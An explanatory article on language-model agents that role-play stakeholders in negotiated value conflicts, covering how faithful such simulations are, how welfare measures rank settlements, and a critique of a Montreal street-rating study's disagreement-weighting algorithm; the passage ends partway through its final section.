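# Simulating conflicts between stakeholders' values with AI agents, and whether the simulations represent those values faithfully

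## What a stakeholder simulation is and what it would mean for it to be faithful

In a stakeholder simulation, language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, play the parties to a dispute. Researchers give each model a part, such as a wheelchair user, a retired resident or a city planner. They set a limit such as a budget, let the models bargain in writing, and score the settlement. Similar but older methods include tabletop exercises, in which emergency planners talk through imagined crises, and social scientists' agent-based models, in which simple programmed agents follow fixed rules. Unlike these programs, language models can respond to an ambiguous message, argue about it and give reasons in ordinary prose, so a simulated dispute now reads much like a real one. Researchers disagree about whether it shows what real wheelchair users or planners want.

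### Stakeholders and value conflicts

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) uses "stakeholders" for the individuals or groups that an AI system affects, and contrasts them with "shareholders", such as the companies that develop it. Bargaining simulations use the word more loosely, for both the planner who will sign a building contract and the resident who will live with the result. A *stakeholder agent* is a language model that researchers have instructed or trained to speak and bargain for one such person or group.

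Suppose a town has 600,000 euros to spend on an old cobbled street. Flat paving from wall to wall would cost 400,000. Four other measures would cost 200,000 each: a smooth strip through the cobbles, ramps at the shop doors, benches with shade trees, and better lighting. The town cannot pay for everything, so it has to choose a *package*, a combination of measures that fits the budget and that someone proposes as one settlement.

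Part of the disagreement over this street may be about facts. If a planner believes the shops already have ramps, a walk down the street will settle that. But even when everyone knows the costs and has seen the doorsteps, the seniors may still want benches and the wheelchair users may still want ramps. This is a *value conflict*, a disagreement that persists when all parties have the same facts, because they rank goals differently.

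*Negotiative Alignment* (Mushkani, Berard and Koseki, 2025) reports both kinds of disagreement among Montreal residents, who rated photographs of streets alone and then discussed their ratings in small groups. Discussion cleared up some misunderstandings, such as whether a street had ramps, but disagreements rooted in identity or cultural experience remained. The two kinds are harder to tell apart in practice than in the definition, because a disagreement that remains after one conversation among three to five people may still rest on a fact that nobody raised.

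### How a model comes to play a party

The easiest method is a role prompt, which is a set of instructions given to the model before the conversation starts, such as "You are 58, you use a wheelchair, and you want step-free shops." The prompt contains its writer's beliefs about wheelchair users, and the model fills the gaps from its training.

Researchers can instead supply a record of a real person, such as an interview transcript or a set of survey answers. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) describes 498 agents built from the records of people who answered a 2017 South Korean survey about two unfinished nuclear reactors. A record links the agent to a real person, but it can contain little detail. These profiles included only age, sex, province, occupation and party.

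Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters by training it further on examples of how a person or group talks or chooses. It needs far more material than a prompt does, and the result is harder to inspect because nobody can identify the group's values from the parameters.

### One run, step by step

Simulation designs differ, and the run below combines two well-documented ones. *SoCRATES* (Yun, Park and colleagues, 2026) tests AI mediators. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents AgentMediation, a simulator of Chinese civil disputes.

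At the start of a run, every agent receives the same brief, which covers the history of the dispute, the issues and the options on each issue. In *SoCRATES*, each party also has a private profile with an objective, a starting stance on every issue, a fallback if talks fail, and 100 points divided among the issues. A separate language model, which writes the scenarios, divides the points according to how much each issue matters to that party. The wheelchair user's agent in the invented town might have 45 points for ramps, 40 for the surface, 10 for lighting and 5 for benches.

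Next, the agents state their opening positions. In AgentMediation, the parties and the mediator introduce themselves, and the parties state their claims before any bargaining begins. Proposals follow. In AgentMediation, the mediator writes the first draft, and the parties then agree, object or offer something else. *AGORA* (2026), a simulation of transit planning, uses a different order, in which agents propose, criticise, vote and revise.

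The simulation has to check the total cost of each package. A few lines of ordinary code can reject any package that costs more than 600,000 euros and send the agents back to drop something. Without a binding limit, the agents can agree to build everything, and then no value conflict appears.

A *mediator* is an agent or person with no stake in the conflict who summarises positions, proposes compromises or decides when talks end. *ProMediate* (2025), an earlier test of AI mediators, defines the role as deciding when and how to intervene. In *SoCRATES*, the mediator sees the shared brief and the conversation but not the private profiles, so it has to infer from what the parties say that the seniors care about benches.

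The talks also need a stopping rule, because language models may otherwise continue past an agreement or repeat themselves, as Yun and colleagues note. They end a run when every party signals consensus, when one walks away, or after 100 turns. AgentMediation stops at an agreement, a confirmed disagreement or a limit on rounds, and the mediator must then write a final solution even if the parties have rejected everything so far.

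The last step is scoring. One approach calculates a *utility*, a number for how good an outcome is for one party, directly from the points. Suppose the smooth strip gives the wheelchair user's agent 25 of its 40 surface points, and the seniors' agent has 50 points for benches, 30 for lighting, 15 for the surface (10 for the strip alone) and 5 for ramps. Three packages that each cost exactly 600,000 euros then score as follows.

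| Package | Wheelchair user's agent | Seniors' agent |
|---|---|---|
| A: full paving, ramps | 85 | 20 |
| B: strip, ramps, benches | 75 | 65 |
| C: strip, benches, lighting | 40 | 90 |

Which package is best depends on how one combines the columns, and that is the business of welfare measures.

Another approach scores agreement. In *SoCRATES* a judge, itself a language model, rates agreement on each issue from 1 to 5. The researchers rescale the ratings to run from 0 to 1 and average them into a consensus score S. They run each dispute with and without a mediator and compute

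consensus gain = 100 × (S with mediator − S without) / (1 − S without).

If consensus rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the mediator has closed a third of the remaining gap, which is about what the best of the eight tested models achieved. A high consensus score does not show who gave way, because the score could be high if the wheelchair user's agent gave up the ramps.

### What the runs are for

People use stakeholder simulations, or propose to use them, for at least four purposes, and each requires a different degree of likeness to real people.

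Using a simulation to find options requires the least faithfulness. Li, Shirado and colleagues (2026), in *WhatIf*, let five emergency planners at a university experiment with a simulated evacuation of some 12,000 people from a graduation ceremony. The planners noticed agents with accessibility needs crossing the whole stadium because only one accessible exit was available under some conditions, a problem they had missed in their tabletop exercises. Yet when the same simulator was used for a shooting, agents stood in orderly groups to reach a consensus before they moved, which one planner recognised as nothing like real panic. That failure doesn't undermine the finding about the exit, because anyone can check it against a map. Exploratory work still needs some discipline, and *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) sets minimum standards for it, including that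 a finding should not depend on the exact wording of a prompt.

Agents used for rehearsal need to behave like real people, since a negotiator who practises against an opponent who gives in too easily learns the wrong lesson. *Ethics Training Agents* (2026) describes a related use, in which people practise group discussion of ethical questions alongside AI participants. Its designers capped the agents' messages at 150 characters after pilot users disliked receiving a lot of text at once. The cap is sensible for teaching, but it makes the agents less realistic, because real opponents don't adjust their messages to suit a learner.

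A simulation that stands in for consultation needs to be the most faithful, because a public body would act on the result as if residents had spoken. Jang and colleagues argue against this use based on their own tests, but they leave open that simulated debates may help people find arguments. The last purpose is to produce training data for other AI systems. Chen and colleagues generated over 14,000 simulated mediations from 330 real disputes, more than confidential human mediation could hope to supply. They made the collection for legal research, but a developer could train an AI mediator on such transcripts, and it would then learn any habits the agents have that people lack.

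### Five senses of faithfulness

*Faithfulness* is the degree to which a simulation matches the people it represents. A simulation has five things to match, and it can easily match some but not others. Agnes, who is fictional, is 58, uses a wheelchair and lives just off the cobbled street, which is also fictional.

Agnes's *stated values* are what she says when asked. She names ramps first, complains about years of broken promises and admits that she likes the look of the cobbles. An agent can raise the right topic and still misrepresent what she says about it. *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles* (Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher, 2026) had three language models write social media posts as people with disabilities and compared them with posts by disabled Reddit users. The models' posts were too positive and left out much of the hardship. Agnes's agent might make similar errors, but the study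 doesn't establish that it would, because the models date from 2023 and 2024 and the prompts named conditions such as blindness and cerebral palsy but never wheelchair use.

*Trade-offs* are how much of one thing she would give up to get another. Agnes talks about ramps because people always ask her about them, but she rarely shops on the street and crosses it every evening in the dark. If she had to divide 100 points, she would put 50 on the surface (40 for the strip alone), 35 on lighting, 10 on ramps and 5 on benches. Package A is then worth 60 to her, B 55 and C 80. Her agent uses points that someone derived from her interview, and it puts C last at 40. It could repeat everything she has ever said about the street and still bargain against the package she likes best. To catch this mismatch, researchers have to make people choose. *A Role-Based Multi-Agent Model for Climate Adaptation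 Deliberation Across Living Labs* (2026) describes one way to do this, in which stakeholders compare criteria two at a time and modellers turn the answers into approximate weights.

An agent can have the correct weights and still differ from the stakeholder in its *bargaining conduct*. Agnes says little for an hour, takes offence when the planner calls the strip a gift, and makes no concession until someone else has. An agent with exactly her trade-offs might offer to split the difference in its first message.

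A simulation can also be faithful to the *outcome*, the settlement that the real parties would reach. Suppose that Agnes, the seniors and the planner settle on package B after six angry meetings, and their agents settle on B in a dozen polite turns. The simulation has the right outcome but the wrong conduct. The match may also be luck, since picking one of the three packages at random would be right a third of the time. If the town cut the budget, the agents could reach a quite different settlement from the real parties, because they give way early and Agnes does not.

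The Korean reactor study includes a match between simulated and real results that means less than it seems to. The survey was part of a public deliberation in which support for finishing the reactors barely moved during the final three-day session, from 59.3 to 59.2 per cent of those who took a side. Simulated panels built on six different models all ended with a majority against finishing them. When Jang and colleagues told each agent which side its real counterpart had taken at the start, the final figures came closer to the real ones, mostly because the agents took the side they were told to take. The simulated talks were much more limited than the real session, which had experts and moderators, so the study tests the whole procedure, not just the models.

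*Endorsement* is Agnes's own decision, after reading the transcript, about whether she accepts the agent as speaking for her. She might accept an agent that argues for things she had never thought of because it argues better than she does, or reject one that matches her in every other respect because nobody asked her permission. Her acceptance would not commit any other wheelchair user to accepting the agent.

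Several designs include a step that resembles endorsement but doesn't involve the person being simulated. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), agents modelled on lawmakers judge how well a draft party statement represents their views, and AgentMediation takes its satisfaction scores from the agents that play the disputants. These ratings measure how well one model output fits another, so Agnes could object to both outputs without changing the score.

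Many designs take a party's values as given, so these distinctions never come up. *Fair Agents* (Forster, Müllner and colleagues, 2026) discusses systems that balance the interests of groups such as tourists, hotels and local communities. It observes that recent methods assume stakeholders can state their values cleanly as fixed policies, and that how to elicit, validate and refine those values "remains underexplored". Fixed instructions also prevent a party from changing its mind during the talks, which is one reason Mushkani and colleagues propose updating each group's weight and preferences between rounds.

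When an agent's instructions are the only standard, a fidelity test can only check whether the agent matches them. Yun and colleagues tested whether DeepSeek-V3.2, the model that plays their disputants, shows the persona it was given, and they report 87.2 per cent accuracy. This is good evidence that the model can act composed or hot-headed on request, but it is no evidence about any actual disputant. Although the cases come from real conflicts, another language model wrote the parties' stances and divided their 100 points.

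## Welfare measures for comparing negotiated outcomes

A welfare measure combines the parties' utilities into a single number so that a researcher can rank settlements. Economists have devised several measures, which often produce different rankings. In *Negotiating Socially Optimal Allocations of Resources*, Endriss, Maudet and colleagues (2011) study software agents that trade goods, and they treat the choice of measure as a technical design decision. If several countries have paid for a satellite together, each should get a fair share of its time, while in an online marketplace the overall profit may be all that matters. Treating the choice as technical works for agents that only trade. When agents represent residents, however, choosing a measure means deciding whose losses are acceptable, and a town council would have to defend that choice in public.

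### One dispute, three packages

Suppose the town with the cobbled street also wants to refurbish its library. Parents, students and pensioners each have an agent that scores three new packages from 0 to 10, and every group gets 0 if talks fail. The table gives the scores and five measures of each package. For the Gini coefficient, lower is better.

| Package | Parents | Students | Pensioners | Total utility | Worst-group utility | Nash product | Smallest share of best result | Gini |
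|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8 | 2 | 20 | 2 | 160 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| B | 6 | 5 | 5 | 16 | 5 | 150 | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| C | 8 | 7 | 4 | 19 | 4 | 224 | 0.80 | 0.14 |

Each package ranks first in at least one column. In the formulas below, n is the number of parties, uᵢ is party i's utility under a package, and dᵢ is what party i gets if talks fail.

### Total utility and the worst-off group

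*Total utility* is u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ, and package A has the most. The classic argument for adding utilities is the economist John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem. As *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) summarises it, a society must rank risky prospects by a weighted sum of its members' utilities if its preferences between those prospects obey the standard axioms of expected utility and it is indifferent whenever all its members are. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, so giving each library group a weight of 1 is a further assumption, and an odd one if the town has 3,000 pensioners and 300 students.

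Total utility's main fault is that it ignores who gets what. Package A's total is one point higher than package C's, but A gives the pensioners 2 points instead of 4.

*Worst-group utility* is the smallest of the uᵢ, and the *maximin* rule chooses the package that makes it largest. Here that is package B, with a worst-group utility of 5. People who argue for putting the weakest member of society first usually cite the political philosopher John Rawls. The rule's flaw is that it counts only the worst-off group's utility. Package B gives the pensioners one point more than C, but it gives the parents and the students two points fewer each.

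Maximin also leaves ties, which the *leximin* rule breaks by comparing the lowest utilities, then the second-lowest, and so on. Endriss and colleagues give an example with three agents and two goods, in which at least one agent always receives nothing. The lowest utility is therefore always 0, so maximin ranks all the allocations equally. Leximin ranks utilities of 0, 2 and 5 above 0, 0 and 17, even though their total is 7 rather than 17.

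In *Distributed Negotiation under Uncertainty as a Foundation for Theories of Social Welfare*, Dégremont and Endriss (2011) trace the dispute between these two measures to attitudes to risk. Their agents trade goods believing that, once negotiation ends, each will be randomly assigned some agent's identity, along with that agent's goods and tastes. Agents who judge a gamble by its worst possible result reach the allocation that gives the worst-off agent the highest utility, while agents who judge it by its average result reach the one with the highest total utility. This result depends on reassigning goods and tastes together, and it assumes that no agent bluffs.

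With hundreds of simulated residents instead of three groups, one odd agent can determine the minimum. Some researchers therefore prefer a *low-percentile satisfaction* score, such as the 10th percentile, which roughly nine in ten agents reach or exceed. This score is less affected by single agents, but it ignores how badly off the agents below it are. If six of a hundred simulated residents use wheelchairs and all six are already in the bottom tenth, their scores could drop to 0 without changing the 10th percentile.

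### Gains over a fallback

The *Nash product* is (u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂) × … × (uₙ − dₙ), so it is zero if any one factor is zero. Package C has the highest, at 224. *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (2026) gives the usual reason for multiplying, which is that the product encourages fairness and prevents any one player from getting nothing.

A deeper reason comes from the mathematician John Nash, who derived the product from four conditions. Gupta, Karabag and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities*, list them:

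- No other settlement is better for everyone.
- The order in which one lists the parties makes no difference.
- Removing settlements that nobody chose does not change the choice.
- Multiplying one party's utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, does not change the choice either.

Nash's derivation assumes a continuous range of settlements, which the parties can create by agreeing to lotteries between packages. Researchers can still compute the product for a short list of packages, but then the four conditions alone don't require them to use it.

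The Nash product favors whoever has the best alternative to a deal. Suppose a donor has promised the parents a playroom elsewhere, worth 6 to them, if talks fail. Their gain is then 4 under package A, 0 under B and 2 under C. The products become 64, 0 and 56, so A ranks first. The pensioners drop from 4 to 2 because the parents now have a better alternative. This may accurately predict how real talks would end, but it is harder to defend as a standard of fairness.

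Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a different solution in 1975. Let mᵢ be the best result that party i could attain. The party's share of it is

(uᵢ − dᵢ) / (mᵢ − dᵢ).

In a continuous problem, Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution makes these shares equal. With a list of packages, the corresponding rule is to choose the one whose smallest share is largest. The best results for parents, students and pensioners are 10, 8 and 5. Package C gives them shares of 0.80, 0.88 and 0.80, so it wins again. Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced Nash's condition about unchosen settlements with the condition that nobody should end up worse off if more settlements become possible and everyone's best result stays the same.

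The drawback of dropping Nash's condition is that an agent can shift the outcome by making an extreme proposal. Suppose the pensioners' agent proposes package D, worth 10 to the pensioners and 0 to everybody else. No other group would sign it, but it doubles the pensioners' best attainable result, so their share under C falls to 0.40. The smallest share under B is now 0.50, so B wins.

### Inequality

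The *Gini coefficient* is the sum of |uᵢ − uⱼ| over all ordered pairs of parties, divided by 2n² times the mean utility. *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (2025) applies it to the gains of language-model agents that negotiate as stakeholders. The original study compared one agent's score with the group's average, which does not show how the other agents divided the remaining gains. The coefficient includes every pair and stays the same when all scores double, so researchers can compare disputes with different point scales.

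But the Gini coefficient is a poor guide to which package to choose. A package worth 1 to every library group has a coefficient of 0, so it ranks above B. Endriss and colleagues describe a less obvious failure, in which two agents with utilities of 3 and 7 could swap goods and end up with 12 and 5. The swap raises the lower utility from 3 to 5, but widens the gap and raises the Gini coefficient slightly, from 0.20 to 0.21. And with only three groups the coefficient cannot exceed two-thirds, so a value of 0.5 represents far more inequality among three groups than among a thousand people.

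Sometimes the choice of measure hardly matters. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) tests language models as buyers and sellers on 160 tasks and scores the deals by sum, minimum and product. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview ranks first on all three, and the other models change places only when their scores are nearly tied. But a failed deal scores 0 on every measure, so a model that closes more deals rises on all three. The library packages are a harder test of whether the measures agree, because each is a completed agreement and the only question is how to divide the benefits.

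### Comparing one group's numbers with another's

Now suppose the pensioners' agent is more emphatic and doubles all its scores, to 4 for A, 10 for B and 8 for C. The library and the pensioners are the same as before.

| Measure | Best package, original scores | Best package, pensioners' scores doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Total utility | A (20) | C (23) |
| Worst-group utility | B (5) | C (7) |
| Gini coefficient | B (0.04) | C (0.03) |
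| Nash product | C (224) | C (448) |
| Smallest share of best result | C (0.80) | C (0.80) |

Doubling one factor doubles every product, so the order of the products can't change. Shares don't change either, because the best result doubles along with the rest. Total and worst-group utility both depend on comparisons between groups. Total utility requires only that one more point be worth as much to a pensioner as to a student, while worst-group utility requires that a pensioner at 4 be worse off than a student at 7. If an agent adds 3 to every score just because it is more cheerful, package A still has the highest total, but C now has the highest worst-group utility.

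An agent's self-reported score does not support either comparison. If one language model gives a score of 4 for the pensioners and another gives 7 for the students, each number depends on the prompt and on how that model tends to use rating scales, and nothing ties the two to a common amount of benefit. Giving every party 100 points to divide, as *SoCRATES* does, creates a common scale only by assumption. Someone who can't leave home without a smooth surface gets the same 100 points as someone who would like a bench. A simulation can instead measure something with a shared unit, such as the number of shop doors each group can get through, but it then no longer measures everything the groups care about.

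Exaggeration can also change which option wins under the Nash product. Suppose the pensioners' agent still prefers B to C and C to A, but exaggerates the gaps by reporting 1 for A, 10 for B and 4 for C. The products become 80, 300 and 224, so B now wins under both the Nash product and the smallest-share rule. Gupta and colleagues point out that such exaggeration can happen unintentionally whenever somebody fits numbers to data that contain only comparisons, as developers do when they train language models on human preferences.

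The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings satisfies five conditions that each seem plausible, which is a problem for comparing packages using only each group's ranking of them, without numbers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, Amartya Sen concluded that rankings contain too little information for satisfactory social choices. Blackorby and Bossert (2004) likewise argue in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* that the most promising way around Arrow's result is to use richer information, including comparisons between people. But Roberts (2006) argues in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* that even when both levels and differences in well-being can be compared between people, the feasible rules must ignore a range of distributional issues.

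Many researchers deal with incompatible scales by rescaling. *Min-max normalisation* within a scenario replaces a score s by

(s − lowest) / (highest − lowest),

where the lowest and highest are those that occurred in that scenario. Applied to each library group separately, it gives the parents 1, 0 and 0.5 for packages A, B and C, the students 1, 0 and 0.67, and the pensioners 0, 1 and 0.67. The emphatic agent's doubling now has no effect. But the worst-group score of package B has fallen to 0, level with A, although no group gave B less than 5 out of 10. Zero no longer means that a group gets nothing. It means that the group liked this package least of those compared.

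The same formula turns both 7.0, 7.1 and 7.2 and 0, 5 and 10 into 0, 0.5 and 1. A settlement that everybody dislikes can therefore have a normalised satisfaction score of 1 if the alternatives were worse. Averaging over many scenarios gives a trivial difference in one as much weight as a serious difference in another. Adding a very bad option to a scenario also makes the others look better.

*MASTraceBench* (2026) divides each player's payoff in its negotiation games by what that player would get from owning every item. A payoff of zero stays at zero, but the method treats owning everything as equally valuable to every player. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) puts environmental and monetary outcomes on comparable numerical ranges, but notes that this does not assume a unit of each has equal subjective value. The same caution applies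 to planning simulations that report "Satisfaction" and "Inclusion", and to the indices that Mushkani and colleagues devised for Montreal's streets.

### Guarantees and their conditions

Mathematicians and computer scientists have proved that some procedures reach outcomes that are fair by a stated measure. Three of these results are directly relevant to stakeholder agents.

Endriss and colleagues consider a finite set of agents who own indivisible goods and exchange them in deals of any size. If the agents can also pay each other, a deal can leave every participant better off exactly when it raises total utility, because only then do the winners gain enough to compensate the losers. Any sequence of such deals therefore ends at the highest possible total utility, but the worst-off agent may end up with far less than the worst-off agent would have under another allocation. *How Equitable is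 Rational Negotiation?* (Estivie, Chevaleyre and colleagues, 2006) gives an example in which two agents have utilities of 5 and 1 and could move to 2 and 3. The move would help the worse-off agent, but the richer agent would lose 3 and the poorer one would gain only 2, so the poorer agent could not pay enough to compensate the richer one and still benefit.

The agents need a different rule for accepting deals if they are to reach the egalitarian optimum, where the lowest utility is as high as possible. Endriss and colleagues call a deal *equitable* if it raises the lowest utility among the agents who take part in it, and they prove that any sequence of equitable deals eventually reaches this optimum. The agents have to share and compare their utilities, which brings back the problem of the emphatic pensioner. They must also be able to find complicated deals. For any deal that doesn't split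 into separate smaller ones, Endriss and colleagues construct a case in which the agents can't reach the optimum without it. A protocol that allows only two-party swaps therefore can't guarantee that the agents will reach the optimum.

Estivie and colleagues consider self-interest much more realistic than the "idealised concept of equitable deals", and Dégremont and Endriss call the equitable criterion arguably much less convincing than ordinary rationality. Endriss and colleagues had already argued that an agent can be autonomous and still accept rules that its society imposes. That defence is reasonable for software, but if a researcher tells the parents' agent to accept whatever helps the worst-off group, and the agents then settle on package B, the settlement follows from the instruction and is weak evidence about parents. The theorem also applies to goods that each have a single owner,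 whereas everybody in the library shares the same heating.

Gupta and colleagues avoid utility numbers altogether. A settlement in their method is a point in a continuous space, such as a division of 600,000 euros between paving, ramps and benches. The mediator suggests a slightly different division, and each agent answers only "yes", "no" or "indifferent". From enough answers, the mediator can estimate the direction in which each agent most wants to move, and also find each agent's favourite point. It then changes the proposal by

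α × the sum over all parties of (distance to party i's favourite point) × (party i's preferred direction),

where α is a step size that shrinks over time and each direction has length 1.

The mediator needs the distances as well as the directions. If one party wants to be at 0 on a line and the other at 1, their directions cancel out between those points, so a mediator who only added them would stay where it started. With distances included, the party further from its favourite point gets more weight, and the proposal settles at one half. The mediator never sees utilities, so an agent can change its own in any way that preserves its order of preference without affecting the result. Gupta and colleagues also prove that no method limited to directions can always find the Nash or the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, so theirs is a separate standard of fairness rather than an easier way to compute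 either of those.

The guarantee requires that any blend of two possible settlements is also possible, and that each party's dissatisfaction is a smooth, convex function of the settlement. The proof that the process converges from any starting point needs strong convexity, which roughly means that dissatisfaction grows at an increasing rate as the settlement moves away from the party's favourite. The process then ends where no small change would help everyone. Fixed packages such as those for the library don't meet these conditions, because there are no settlements between A and B.

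The method still requires comparison, but of distances instead of utilities. Measuring the bench budget in a different unit from the paving budget can therefore change the answer. Agents can also still gain by misstating their favourite points. On a line, the method picks the average of the favourites. If one party wants 0.3 and the other wants 1, the first gets 0.65 by being honest, but it can get 0.5, which is closer to what it wants, by claiming to want 0.

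In a test with simulated investors, Gupta and colleagues let the mediator ask each agent between 1 and 10,000 questions at every step, and the results became more accurate with more questions. This also limits the method in practice, because a person like Agnes would not answer 10,000 questions about benches, though a language model can.

*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (Blair and Larson, 2026) presents methods for writing a statement that a whole group could accept. Blair and Larson prompt a language model with each participant's opinion and use the probability it assigns to a statement's wording as that participant's utility. One of their methods draws the statement by lottery, with odds that maximise the Nash product of the participants' expected utilities.

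Such a lottery lies in the *ex-ante core*, which protects minorities. For example, four members of a group of ten control 40 per cent of the probability. Suppose they could assign that 40 per cent to statements of their choice and count the other 60 per cent as worthless. If this left none of the four worse off than under the original lottery, and at least one better off, the original lottery would lie outside the core. In a small simulation, Blair and Larson found that always choosing the statement with the highest total utility failed this test badly, and increasingly so as opinions polarised.

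"Ex ante" means before the draw, so the statement drawn may still suit the four members badly. The method must also list every candidate statement, which is impossible for all but very short texts. Blair and Larson shorten the list by building statements from larger chunks of text. The guarantee then covers only the statements on the shorter list, and they prove that the best lottery over that list can be worse than the best lottery over the full list by an arbitrarily large factor.

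A town usually needs one statement rather than a lottery, so Blair and Larson search for the wording that gives the least satisfied participant the highest utility. They state that this search has no guarantee. On three test issues, their best search averaged 2.87 on a measure of how unlikely the statement is under the least satisfied participant's model, where lower is better. The Habermas Machine, a system that drafts group statements and revises them after criticism, averaged 15.69. The comparison favours the search because it used this measure as its target. The Habermas Machine's statements also came from a different language model.

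In the worst-off comparison, a participant may also look worst-off only because their opinion is vague, which leaves the model uncertain and gives every wording a low probability. The core does not have this weakness because it stays the same when one participant's probabilities are multiplied by a constant.

All these results assume that the input preferences are correct. Blair and Larson did check theirs, using 42 people who had written down their views on abortion and rated five statements. The model's probabilities agreed better with the ratings when it was given more of a person's text, but the correlation remained "somewhat low" even with the full text.

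In the cobbled street example, an error in one agent's values changes which package is best. With the agents' points, and failed talks counted as 0, package B (strip, ramps and benches) is best on every measure in this section. If Agnes's own values replace her agent's, package C (strip, benches and lighting) is best on all of them. A researcher who trusted the agent would have recommended B whichever measure she chose, and the agreement between the measures would have made her more confident.

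## The Montreal street study: from residents' ratings to bargaining agents

Agnes's agent argued for the wrong package because someone guessed her priorities from what she said about ramps. Mushkani and colleagues instead started by asking 35 Montreal residents, including wheelchair users, seniors and LGBTQ people, to judge the city's streets. The March 2025 version of their paper reports these judgements and an algorithm for combining them. The third version adds a pilot in which language models play the stakeholders and bargain over a package under a budget, with help from a neutral mediator.

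The researchers call their approach *negotiative alignment*. A system that follows it keeps each group's view as a separate input and gives more attention to groups that disagree, instead of averaging everyone's ratings at the start. They favour this because a single average can hide what marginalised residents think of a street.

The study includes residents, agents, a budget and a mediator, so a reader can trace the residents' values part of the way to a negotiated package, but the residents' involvement ends before the bargaining begins.

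### What the residents did

The researchers held 28 interviews about what makes a street welcoming or usable. Twelve people then rated 20 streets, and 17 people ranked seven images on 12 criteria. Mushkani's doctoral thesis, *The urban right to AI* (2026), describes the ratings in more detail. Photographs from 60 vantage points represented the 20 streets. The raters, who included both established residents and newcomers, scored the streets from 1 to 4 on inclusivity, accessibility, aesthetics and practicality.

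Ratings show whether a group finds a street acceptable, which a ranking can't show. Someone ranking images of seven pleasant streets still has to put one last, but someone rating them can give every street a 4. However, one group's 2 may not mean the same as another's. The street studies used a written scoring guide, which helps less for a criterion as broad as inclusivity.

Discussion settled some questions of fact but not the value conflicts. Mushkani adds that agreement was higher on some qualities visible in a photograph than on social ones such as inclusivity. This makes sense, because people who disagree about a ramp can look at the photograph again, but it won't show them whether a passer-by will stare at a couple holding hands.

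Including newcomers makes value conflicts harder to identify, because an established resident may know that a street floods or feels unsafe at night, while a newcomer can judge only from the photograph. If their ratings differ, a researcher who gives the agents representing them opposing values could misrepresent a difference in knowledge as a value conflict.

The tasks also didn't capture how residents would trade one criterion for another, which a bargaining agent needs. A resident who gives one street a 2 for accessibility and another a 3 for aesthetics hasn't said how much beauty she would give up for a ramp, and ranking the images on each criterion separately doesn't reveal this either. The residents stated their values in some detail, but a budget forces choices between criteria, so someone still has to supply the trade-offs.

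### The reweighting algorithm

The 2025 version combines the ratings of six subgroups into one consensus score. The subgroups start with equal weight, so the first consensus is the plain average. The algorithm then adds weight to each subgroup in proportion to how far its rating is from that consensus, and rescales the weights to add up to 1.

Mushkani and colleagues illustrate the reweighting with Vivian Avenue, which the subgroups rated 3.0, 2.0, 1.7, 2.0, 2.0 and 1.7. The unweighted average is 2.067.

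| Subgroups | Rating | Distance from average | Share of all distance, each | Old weight, each | New weight, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.0 | 0.933 | 0.500 | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| Three | 2.0 | 0.067 | 0.036 | 0.167 | 0.101 |
| Two | 1.7 | 0.367 | 0.196 | 0.167 | 0.182 |

With the new weights the consensus is 2.224. The residents' own group rating, which they settled on together, was 2.6, so the algorithm has moved in the right direction. (The appendix has 1.9 in this row where the worked example has 1.7, a slip that makes little difference.)

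The subgroup that liked the street best gained the most from the extra weight, with its weight doubling. The two subgroups that liked the street least gained hardly any, and the consensus moved further from them. Readers told that the method "embraces disagreement" to reach fairer outcomes might expect the opposite.

The algorithm is symmetrical, so it would amplify a lone complaint just as strongly. If one subgroup had rated the street 1.0, three had rated it 2.0 and two had rated it 2.3, the plain average would be 1.93, and one round would lower it to 1.78. Weighting by disagreement favours a dissenting minority whether it is the worst-off group or the most comfortable one. A designer who wants to protect the worst-off has to give weight to low scores, as maximin does, rather than to unusual ones.

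One defence of the rule as it stands is that an unusual rating, whether high or low, may reflect information that the other raters lack. The subgroup that gave Vivian Avenue a 3.0 may have noticed something good about the street and persuaded the others during the discussion. The residents' group rating of 2.6 is consistent with this, since it is higher than five of the six subgroup ratings. But this defends the rule as a way of finding out what a street is like, which is a separate question from whether the rule is fair.

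### Three indices

Mushkani and colleagues propose three indices for monitoring a negotiation. *Disagreement coverage* measures how much of the difference between viewpoints the system registers. *Negotiation progress* measures how far successive rounds reconcile the viewpoints, and *identity preservation* measures how much of each group's original position remains in the result.

The paper and its accompanying Python code define the first index differently. The paper's formula compares the groups with one another, while the code compares each group with the consensus. If both are simple average distances, the subgroups' ratings of Vivian Avenue differ by an average of 0.49 points from one another and 0.31 points from their plain average. After the round of reweighting, the first figure is still 0.49, because no subgroup has changed its rating, but the second has risen to 0.42, because the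 consensus has moved away from most of them. A researcher who used the code could therefore report a change in disagreement even though no subgroup's rating had changed.

The other two indices trade off against each other. If every group keeps its original position, the groups' identities are preserved but the talks have reconciled nothing. If the groups move closer together, they give up some part of their original positions. Whether that is a loss depends on why they moved. A senior might raise her rating of a street because she learned that it has benches, or because she is tired of arguing, and only in the second case has she lost something worth preserving. An index computed from ratings would be the same in both cases, so a researcher would have to read the discussion to distinguish them.

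### A comparison with the residents' group ratings

The appendix of the 2025 version allows a more direct test. It covers 80 cases (20 streets, each rated on four criteria) and lists the subgroups' ratings, the algorithm's consensus rating and the rating the residents negotiated for each case. If weighting by disagreement resembles how people negotiate, the algorithm's rating should usually be closer to the negotiated one than the plain average is.

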